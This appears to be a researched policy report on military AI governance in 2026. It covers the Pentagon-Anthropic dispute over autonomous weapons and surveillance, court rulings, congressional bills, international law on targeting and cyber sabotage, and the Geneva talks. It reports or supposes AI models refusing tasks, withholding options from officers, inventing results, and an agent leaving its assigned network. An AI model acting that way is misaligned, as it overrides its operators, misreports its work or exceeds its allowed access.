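Staff who choose targets follow a separate document, the joint targeting doctrine, which the Pentagon revised in April 2026 without an announcement. Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that a new chapter describes a move from people starting each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That would be a move from humans in the loop to humans on the loop. The chapter adds that the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems".

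Bloomberg News calls the document the most explicit sign yet that the Pentagon wants to remove people from life-and-death decisions. But the chapter is about the future of targeting, and the document also warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight and keeps commanders responsible for following the law of war. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but doesn't supply any.

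On 5 June President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required it to review the directive every year. The deadline was 3 September, and three months later the Pentagon does not appear to have published an update. The memorandum does not specify whether the new rules should be stricter or looser. It calls only for the "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command and the administration's AI policy.

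Opinions differ on how much should change. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues that the definitions need only an update, although people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Michael Horowitz, who led the 2022 update of the directive and has since studied automation bias, told NOTUS that he is not very worried, because he trusts the military to prioritise reliability. The military has good reason to avoid weapons that miss or endanger its own troops, but less reason to notice errors that harm only foreign civilians, as the delays after Minab suggest.

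### How the dispute with Anthropic began

In July 2025 Anthropic announced an agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth told his department to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, as part of a strategy to turn the armed forces into what a January memo called an "AI-first" force. According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon then sought to remove safeguards in Anthropic's contract against using Claude in fully autonomous weapons and for mass domestic surveillance.

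Anthropic refused. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force. Neither refusal applied to Claude's reported use in Maven, where people still approved the targets.

On 27 February, after negotiations failed, Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. This label lets the government bar its staff and contractors from using a company's products. The next day, US forces attacked Iran while Claude was still in use inside Maven. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and the Pentagon instructed some contractors to remove Anthropic's products from certain systems.

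The use of Claude in the Iran campaign can support either side of the dispute. If the Pentagon seriously feared that Claude would refuse orders during an operation, it was strange to start a war while relying on it. But a military that relies so heavily on a model also has more to lose if the model refuses.

The Pentagon has also made agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI, so it could use other models. It is unclear how far it has got with replacing Claude in Maven. In June Bloomberg News still described Anthropic as a supplier to the Pentagon's classified networks, and officials do not seem to have announced since then that they have finished replacing Claude. The Pentagon would need to test any new model in Maven, because models make different errors and, as the war games suggest, differ in how readily they recommend force.

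### Why two courts reached different results

Hegseth had based the designation on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a separate court. In August a federal court in California ruled for Anthropic in the case involving a provision of military procurement law. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court found that the statute did not permit the designation and that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for speaking publicly about AI policy.

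On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled two to one for the government under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The court found that the designation had "ample support" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges in Washington accepted the California court's view that the procurement provision requires a bad motive and that Anthropic had none. But they held that the 2018 act requires no such motive, though the dissenting judge thought it did.

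The government's evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a potential military operation would violate its terms of use. The Pentagon argued that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. The court asked only whether this concern was reasonable, and resolved doubts about the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake. Its ruling is therefore weak evidence that Claude would fail in combat.

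Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer adds two facts that weaken the government's case: Anthropic had already resolved the refusals, and the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery. The court thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. By that standard, almost any company that trains and updates a model for the Pentagon could influence it. Anthropic differed from other such companies by openly insisting on limits.

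On 15 October, Anthropic asked the court to reconsider (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Five days later, 17 former national security officials supported the company in a brief, arguing that the Pentagon had announced its decision before supplying the reasons (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The formal determination came four days after the announcement, which is consistent with their argument, though officials may have begun their review earlier.

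On 18 November the government urged the full court to reject the rehearing request, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court does not appear to have decided yet. Until it does, the exclusion under the 2018 act stands despite Anthropic's victory in California.

### Should a supplier be able to say no?

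The government argues that decisions about using force should rest with people who can be held accountable for them. Voters can remove a president, and courts and Congress can restrain the Pentagon, but none of them chose Anthropic's managers. If the model refuses to help a commander carry out a lawful order, a private company has in effect overruled the chain of command. "Any lawful use" also has limits, because the Constitution and the law of armed conflict still apply.

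Even with those limits, US policy permits autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive or waive the senior review. A supplier that accepts "any lawful use" therefore agrees in advance to uses that the Pentagon does not allow now but may allow later.

On autonomous weapons, Anthropic argues that a manufacturer should not supply a product for a job it believes the product will do badly. The company has some relevant evidence, since its own investigation of the Chinese spying campaign found that Claude had invented results. But the Pentagon could test whether Claude is reliable enough, and the objection would weaken if a later model passed.

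The refusal on surveillance needs a justification other than the model's unreliability, because a more reliable model would make mass surveillance more effective. Here Anthropic is judging what a government should do to its own citizens, and the Pentagon has a stronger case that such judgements belong to elected officials. The counterargument is that a company may decline to sell something for a purpose it thinks wrong, and the government can buy from another company.

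That reply works best when both sides agree on the limits before the sale, and less well if troops come to depend on a model and then discover that it refuses a task. Even then, the argument for control by elected officials mainly justifies ending the contract. To also justify barring contractors from using Claude, the Pentagon has to show that their products could fail it because of Claude. This is plausible for targeting software but much less so for a program that drafts invoices.

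NSPM-11 adopts the government's position. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the troops depend on, prevent its use, or materially modify it without the government's approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against this policy, although they may grant exceptions of up to a year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) reads this as an order to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum doesn't say this directly and never mentions terms of use, but its "prevent use" wording could cover a model trained to refuse certain tasks.

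*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) offers a reason to take the government's concern seriously. It argues that a state can lose control of its decisions to a supplier even with a person in the loop. Suppose an officer asks a model for ways to stop an enemy convoy, and the model finds five but withholds two because of its maker's rules. The officer chooses freely among the other three and approves the attack, but the supplier has helped to determine the outcome. An update could change the list again without the officer knowing why.

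Wei and Shu propose that the state own the software around the model. That software would set the rules, keep the records and require approval for any action, so that the military could replace one model with another. This would reduce a supplier's power without blacklisting anyone. Their argument is conceptual and they haven't tested it by experiment. They are also promoting their own framework, whose inner workings they keep secret. Being able to switch models also wouldn't help an officer judge whether the replacement had left out something important.

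### Testers, civilian-protection staff and lawyers

If suppliers have less say, more depends on the Pentagon's own checks. In October the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes what the officials who worked on them told the auditors:

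- Six of the ten said their teams had identified risks in using the project in operations.
- Four said the project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI.
- Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the project after deployment.

Ten projects are too few to represent 300, and some were at an early stage. The six teams that identified risks had at least looked for them, so they are not necessarily the most worrying. The principles come from a 2021 memo that the GAO's review director said was not a formal instruction. The division that teaches staff about the principles had filled only three of its ten posts by February, and the GAO thought the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

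The Pentagon's operational testing office sets the standards for realistic tests under Directive 3000.09. The administration's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to Liang. Congress would have to approve the cut, and the Senate's draft defence bill would give the office more work on autonomous weapons and military AI.

Hegseth is organising the armed forces to field autonomous systems faster. In a memo of 30 September, he set out a plan for a new autonomous warfare command by October 2027, with a purchasing process built around rapid testing (National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*). The Senate's draft would create a similar command and give it authority over operational testing. The command responsible for fielding these weapons would then help judge whether they were ready, while independent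 testers would have less money to check its work.

Hegseth cut US Central Command's civilian-protection staff before the command prepared the strikes on Iran. The April 2026 targeting doctrine contains more guidance on reducing civilian harm than its predecessor, but the command now has fewer people to apply it.

Military lawyers must review autonomous weapons before development and again before troops receive them. For weapons that shoot down drones, Hegseth has asked for legal reviews within ten days of receiving the necessary information. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that officials who reject a request must also send a signed explanation to a task force, which makes approval easier than rejection. Troops need protection from drones quickly, and a weapon that fires at drones is less likely to kill a civilian than one that targets vehicles.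 But many such defences are exempt from the senior review, so the hurried legal review is one of their few checks.

### What Congress has required so far

Congress has mostly imposed reporting requirements. Under the defence act for fiscal 2024, the Pentagon must report any change to Directive 3000.09 to the defence committees within 30 days and give its reasons. The act for fiscal 2025 requires an annual report, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

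Section 1061 of the act for 2026 adds a duty to notify Congress of any waiver of the directive, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Emerging Technology Observatory's copy of the provision, whose wording may differ from the final act, requires the notice within 30 days after the Pentagon issues a waiver, so Congress could learn of a waiver after troops had started using the weapon. The notice must include the reason for the waiver, its duration and a description of the weapon. These duties all concern the directive or lethal autonomous weapons, so none of them covers targeting software or network attack.

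The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft for fiscal 2027, which it approved on 10 June, goes further by writing the directive's review process into law, so that the Pentagon could no longer abolish it by itself. People would have to be able to supervise and stop autonomous weapons and military AI, and these systems would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would also have to keep a register of failures and near misses. If the record-keeping rule covered Maven, investigators could find out whether the software had contributed to a particular strike.

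According to NOTUS, the draft would also forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". This would extend the directive's phrase to targeting software that the directive leaves out. But the bill does not define that judgment, so an officer who approved a target after 20 seconds might still comply.

The draft bans the use of AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It does not include the ban on using AI to help choose nuclear targets that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. It also would not stop the people who decide from consulting a model.

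The House committee's version would mostly require the Pentagon to update the directive and would leave it more freedom over the content. Negotiators were still working on the final text in early December, so it is unclear which of these provisions will survive. Stand-alone proposals such as the AI Guardrails Act do not appear to have become law either.

Horowitz thinks Congress could help by writing the central role of human judgement into law. A statute could also settle part of the dispute with Anthropic. If Congress prohibited mass domestic surveillance with AI, elected officials would set the limit, and a supplier could accept "any lawful use" without agreeing to such surveillance. The Senate's draft restricts the use of AI to track people in the United States, but Liang finds it less specific on domestic surveillance than the bills other Democratic senators proposed.

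## International rules on targeting software and cyber attacks

No treaty deals specifically with targeting software, AI agents or the use of cyberattacks in war. Governments apply older rules that cover attacks by any means. The most detailed are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and sets out the principles of distinction, proportionality and precautions. Russia, Ukraine and China have joined it. The United States and Israel have not, though both accept many of its rules on attacks as customary law, which binds every state.

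Governments have also made political commitments, which have no legal force. In the table, "weapon release" means the moment of firing.

| Step | Binding law | Political commitment | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion | None on the software itself, but attackers must verify the target | Voluntary advice to protect data and keep audit trails | No duty to check old records before they enter the system |
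| Target nomination | Attackers must do everything feasible to verify, and presume in case of doubt that a house or school is civilian | A declaration by 45 states that software should support human judgement | No minimum accuracy, evidence or time for review |
| Weapon release | Distinction, proportionality and precautions, plus legal review of new weapons | A reported US-Chinese understanding that people stay involved | No treaty on autonomous weapons |
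| Pre-positioning | No treaty forbids hidden access as such | A UN norm that covers damage and disruption, but not access alone | Spying and preparing sabotage look the same in law |
| Sabotage | In war, the rules on attacks, if the operation counts as one; in peace, the bans on force and coercive intervention | The same UN norm | No agreement on whether disabling a system without damage is an "attack" |

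### Who has to verify a recommendation

Article 57 of the protocol requires those who "plan or decide upon an attack" to take precautions, including verifying the target. Software can help, but the duty stays with the staff who used it and the commander who approved the result. When software labels an object a "launcher", an officer must still find out, if feasible, what the label is based on.

Article 52 allows attacks only on objects that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A barracks that has become a clinic no longer qualifies, even if a database still lists it as a barracks. If attackers doubt whether a house or school is in military use, they must presume that it is not. This presumption could have protected the school in Minab only if someone had doubted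 its old label. UN investigators found that the United States had not done enough to verify that target.

The protocol has a similar presumption for people, but does not say how much doubt is enough. If a program rates a man as 90% likely to be a fighter, it is unclear whether the one-in-ten chance of error counts as doubt. If such a chance always counted, armies could rarely attack fighters in civilian clothes, but if it never did, they could set the threshold wherever they liked. The duty to verify narrows the problem, because an officer who could have resolved the uncertainty in an hour would have little excuse for acting on the score alone. Commanders must also judge proportionality, set out in Article 51, for each attack, and a standing limit on civilian deaths per target can't replace that judgement.

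Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires parties to review whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be illegal in some or all circumstances. It is unsettled whether a program that only recommends targets is a "means or method". Even if it is, a review would probably achieve little, because a program that ranks buildings can be used lawfully and the danger arises later, when staff choose the threshold, load the data and decide how long to spend on each target. Article 36 doesn't require states to publish their reviews. The United States is not a party to the protocol, but its Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews of autonomous weapons.

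### Is a power cut an "attack"?

Suppose a substation powers a hospital, 50,000 homes and a rail yard that moves ammunition. Lawyers call such an object dual-use. It can be a lawful target if cutting its power would give the attacker a definite military advantage. Before bombing it, an air force would have to weigh that advantage against the expected civilian harm, including foreseeable deaths in the hospital, and consider less harmful options, such as hitting only the line to the yard.

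Hackers who open the substation's breakers have the same duties only if they are carrying out an "attack", which Article 49 defines as an act of violence against the adversary. Everyone agrees that an operation expected to kill people or destroy equipment qualifies, but opinions differ on one that only stops equipment from working. The table applies the main positions to a power cut that breaks nothing, is not expected to hurt anyone, and ends when staff close the breakers by hand.

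| Who | What counts as an attack | This power cut |
|---|---|---|
| International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), 2019 | An operation designed to disable a computer or network | Attack |
| France, 2019 | The system stops providing its service and, if the effect is temporary, the victim has to act to restore it | Attack |
| Germany, 2021 | Harmful effects on computer systems or data, without physical damage | Probably an attack |
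| Most experts behind the Tallinn Manual, 2017 | Loss of function that requires replacing physical parts | Not an attack |
| Israel, 2020 | Expected physical damage | Not an attack |

The United States has not adopted a single test and looks at the nature and scope of the effects. None of the tests depends on whether a person, a script or an AI agent opened the circuit breakers.

The ICRC argues that under a narrow definition of attack, the law would hardly protect civilians from an operation that shut down their electricity or banking without breaking anything. The word "neutralisation" in Article 52 gives the ICRC's reading some support, because it suggests that the drafters were not thinking only of destruction. But that article defines what armies may target, and the definition of an attack still requires violence. Supporters of the narrow view add that armies have long jammed radios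 without anyone calling it an attack. The French test seems the best compromise, since it counts a blackout that engineers have to repair as an attack, but not jamming that ends when the jammer is switched off.

Some duties apply whether or not a cyber operation counts as an attack. Article 57 requires "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations. Article 54 forbids armies to "render useless" drinking-water installations in order to deny civilians water. That wording covers disabling them, so a city's waterworks is more clearly protected from hackers than its power grid.

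### Hidden access in peacetime

These rules apply only during an armed conflict, so they did not cover the attack on Poland's energy sites. In peacetime, the UN Charter bans the use of force, and customary law bans coercive interference in another state's affairs. An intruder who gets into a power company's network and waits there has not yet used force or coerced the state. Britain said in 2018 that it saw no separate rule of sovereignty forbidding such intrusions, while France holds that penetrating its systems can violate its sovereignty.

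The main political commitment is one of 11 voluntary norms that a group of UN experts agreed in 2015. Under this norm, states should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that breaches their obligations under international law and intentionally damages critical infrastructure or impairs its service to the public. On 23 December 2015, the day hackers cut the power in western Ukraine, the UN General Assembly called on states to follow the norms.

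The norm's record since then is poor. Hackers caused another blackout in Ukraine a year later and attacked the Polish sites in 2025, though Russia denies responsibility. But the norm may have deterred other attacks, so the known violations don't prove that it has had no effect. The norm also gives governments an agreed standard to cite when they impose sanctions. Its wording leaves two large gaps. The phrase "contrary to their obligations" permits sabotage that is lawful in war, and the norm doesn't cover hidden access that has not yet disrupted anything. If US agencies are right about Volt Typhoon, China could therefore accept the norm and keep access to American utilities for years without clearly breaking it.

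### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2023 the parties told a group of government experts to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). This let delegations work on the rules' content before agreeing whether the rules would be binding.

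The talks follow a two-tier approach, in which states would ban some autonomous weapons and limit the use of others. The experts' report of September 2026 restricts systems that cannot comply with the law of armed conflict and says compliance requires human control and judgement. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) welcomes both points but says Russia, the United States and others weakened the rest of the report. The final version dropped references to ethics, to design and development, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

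A ban on weapons that can't comply with the law adds little, since using them is already illegal. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the ICRC wants the tier of banned weapons to include unpredictable weapons and all autonomous weapons that directly target people. The ICRC's proposal would ban an autonomous drone that searches a valley for infantry, but under the weaker version an army could keep it by claiming that it reliably tells soldiers from civilians.

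Opponents of a treaty say existing law is enough. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) agrees that the law already applies to these weapons, but notes that the person who activates one may not know what it will hit, or when and where. The disagreement is largely about whether a commander in that position can still carry out the duties in Article 57. That seems possible if the weapon operates for ten minutes in an empty stretch of sea, but hard to believe if it operates for a day on a busy road. Limits on time, area and type of target would make the duties more specific, which is the best argument for a second tier.

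### Does the draft cover targeting software?

The experts' description of an autonomous weapon mostly doesn't cover targeting software. They describe such a weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Software that recommends a strike to an officer, who then approves it, falls outside this description. The text doesn't specify how much an officer must do for the approval to count as intervention.

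In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), legal scholar Aurel Sari identifies a possible exception. The group's *Rolling text* (2025) referred to a "functionally integrated" combination, but the final version requires only that the parts operate together. If a satellite, an analysis program and a drone found and struck a target without human approval, the analysis program could count as part of the weapon and might then need an Article 36 review. It is unclear whether states intended this result, because the group's chair said the new wording means the same as the old.

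The description also requires that the engagement "results in loss of life". Read literally, this excludes an AI agent that cuts off a town's power without killing anyone. In any case, the convention deals with conventional weapons.

### What the Review Conference decided

The parties met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' text. How many states support new rules depends on the question:

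- 76 states backed moving to negotiations by September, up from 42 that called an earlier draft a sufficient basis for them a year before. Of the 76, 70 are parties to the convention, which is a majority.
- About 100 supported binding rules within a fairly short time at the conference, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters.
- 130 favour a binding instrument by the count of the campaign Stop Killer Robots, as Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, reports.
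- 163 supported a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee in October that called for negotiating an instrument.

The convention works by consensus, so a majority was not enough. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules. The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States and Russia prefer national guidelines. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, which relays the Guardian, quotes diplomats who accused Russia of deliberate obstruction and said the American delegates had looked for a compromise. The article lists China and European states in general as open to a new protocol, but it is inconsistent about Europe, since it also says Britain, France and Germany preferred a non-binding agreement.

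Early on 21 November the conference agreed to spend two more years developing an instrument. The mandate avoids the word "negotiate" because some delegations objected to it, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts may recommend a binding protocol, but the parties do not have to accept one. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement", while the ICRC said states had missed an opportunity. The parties have moved from discussing the elements of an instrument to drafting one, but any one of them can still block it in 2028.

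Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as states did for cluster munitions in 2008. They would not need Russia's consent to ban weapons that target people, but the treaty would not bind Russia, the United States or Israel unless they joined. Ukraine would have a strong reason to stay out while it is fighting an enemy that uses such weapons.

### Voluntary promises on military AI

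The clearest international statement on targeting software comes from the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits, which the Netherlands and South Korea started. The document from the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, calls on states to ensure that decision-support systems "support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". It also says that the degree of human involvement should take account of training, fatigue and the risks of the task. It recommends legal reviews, realistic testing, and audit trails with a way to report incidents.

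Few of the relevant armies have made the promise. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reports that only 35 of the 85 countries at the summit signed on the day. REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later listed 45, including Ukraine, Britain and France, but not the United States, China, Russia or Israel. More than 60 states had endorsed the previous summit's document. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research school, notes that this was the first REAIM document that neither superpower endorsed, and that nobody has said whether there will be another summit.

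The same two founders sponsored UN General Assembly resolutions on military AI in 2024 and 2025. These resolutions are also non-binding, and the second mainly continued the discussion by calling for three days of informal talks in Geneva.

Major nuclear powers have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, but have given little detail. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed human control over the decision itself. Under the narrower 2024 promise, software could detect an apparent missile launch, recommend a response and leave the president five minutes to agree. The broader 2022 promise might rule this out, but SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025) notes that states have yet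 to define which actions people must oversee.

REAIM's expert commission had recommended a binding agreement on the subject, but the summit left it out. RSIS reports that in 2025 every nuclear-armed state voted against or abstained on a General Assembly resolution about AI and nuclear weapons. These states seem willing to promise human control as national policy but not to accept a rule written by other states.

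### The channel between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it in November as a direct way for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents. He also expected them to share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If an American AI agent left its assigned network and entered a Chinese power company's, a prompt warning through the channel might persuade Beijing that nobody had ordered the intrusion.

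As of mid-November, public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). There seems to be no public report that either side has used it. A government whose agents are on a secret mission in a rival's network would have to reveal the mission to warn about an accident, so it may prefer to stay silent.

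Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both this and the account from China's state news agency Xinhua, in which Xi said only that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that no written statement from the talks contains the agreement. "SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI.

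The understanding is therefore weak evidence of a Chinese commitment. Its terms are also loose. A single drone strike may not count as a "major" action, and an officer who approves software's recommendations in seconds still counts as "involved". At the regional summit in Shenzhen that week, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, which makes a formal treaty between the two countries unlikely for now.

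### What an outsider could check

Satellite images, which can be used to count missile silos, can't show whether a drone waits for approval before it attacks. A software update can also make a semi-autonomous aircraft autonomous within hours. Inspectors could test a program on images that weren't used to train it, but they would also have to confirm that the army used the same version in the field, with the same threshold. Few armies would give foreigners that access, because an enemy who knew a model's errors could exploit them.

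Checking what happened after a strike is easier. Wreckage sometimes contains readable code, as Ukraine says it did after the attack on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Records of who approved a target, when, and on what evidence would be more useful, and a state could give them to a neutral investigator without handing over the model. The investigator would need some assurance that nobody had altered the records, which the state could provide by sending a digital fingerprint of each day's log at the time. Such a scheme is harder to demand because the final draft of the Geneva text no longer mentions traceability.

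Hidden network access is even harder to verify. A state can search its own networks, but intruders have stayed in American networks for years before anyone found them. A foreign government that promised to leave could not prove it had done so without listing every network it had entered, which would reveal its methods and its spying.

Sabotage has visible effects, so a promise not to disrupt power or water is easier to monitor than a promise not to gain access. Investigators may still disagree about who was responsible, as they did in Poland. The incident channel has a similar weakness, because a state could blame a deliberate attack on a runaway agent. The receiving government could test that claim by requesting the agent's logs and the details needed to remove it from the network. A state that had lost control of an agent would have good reason to supply them quickly.
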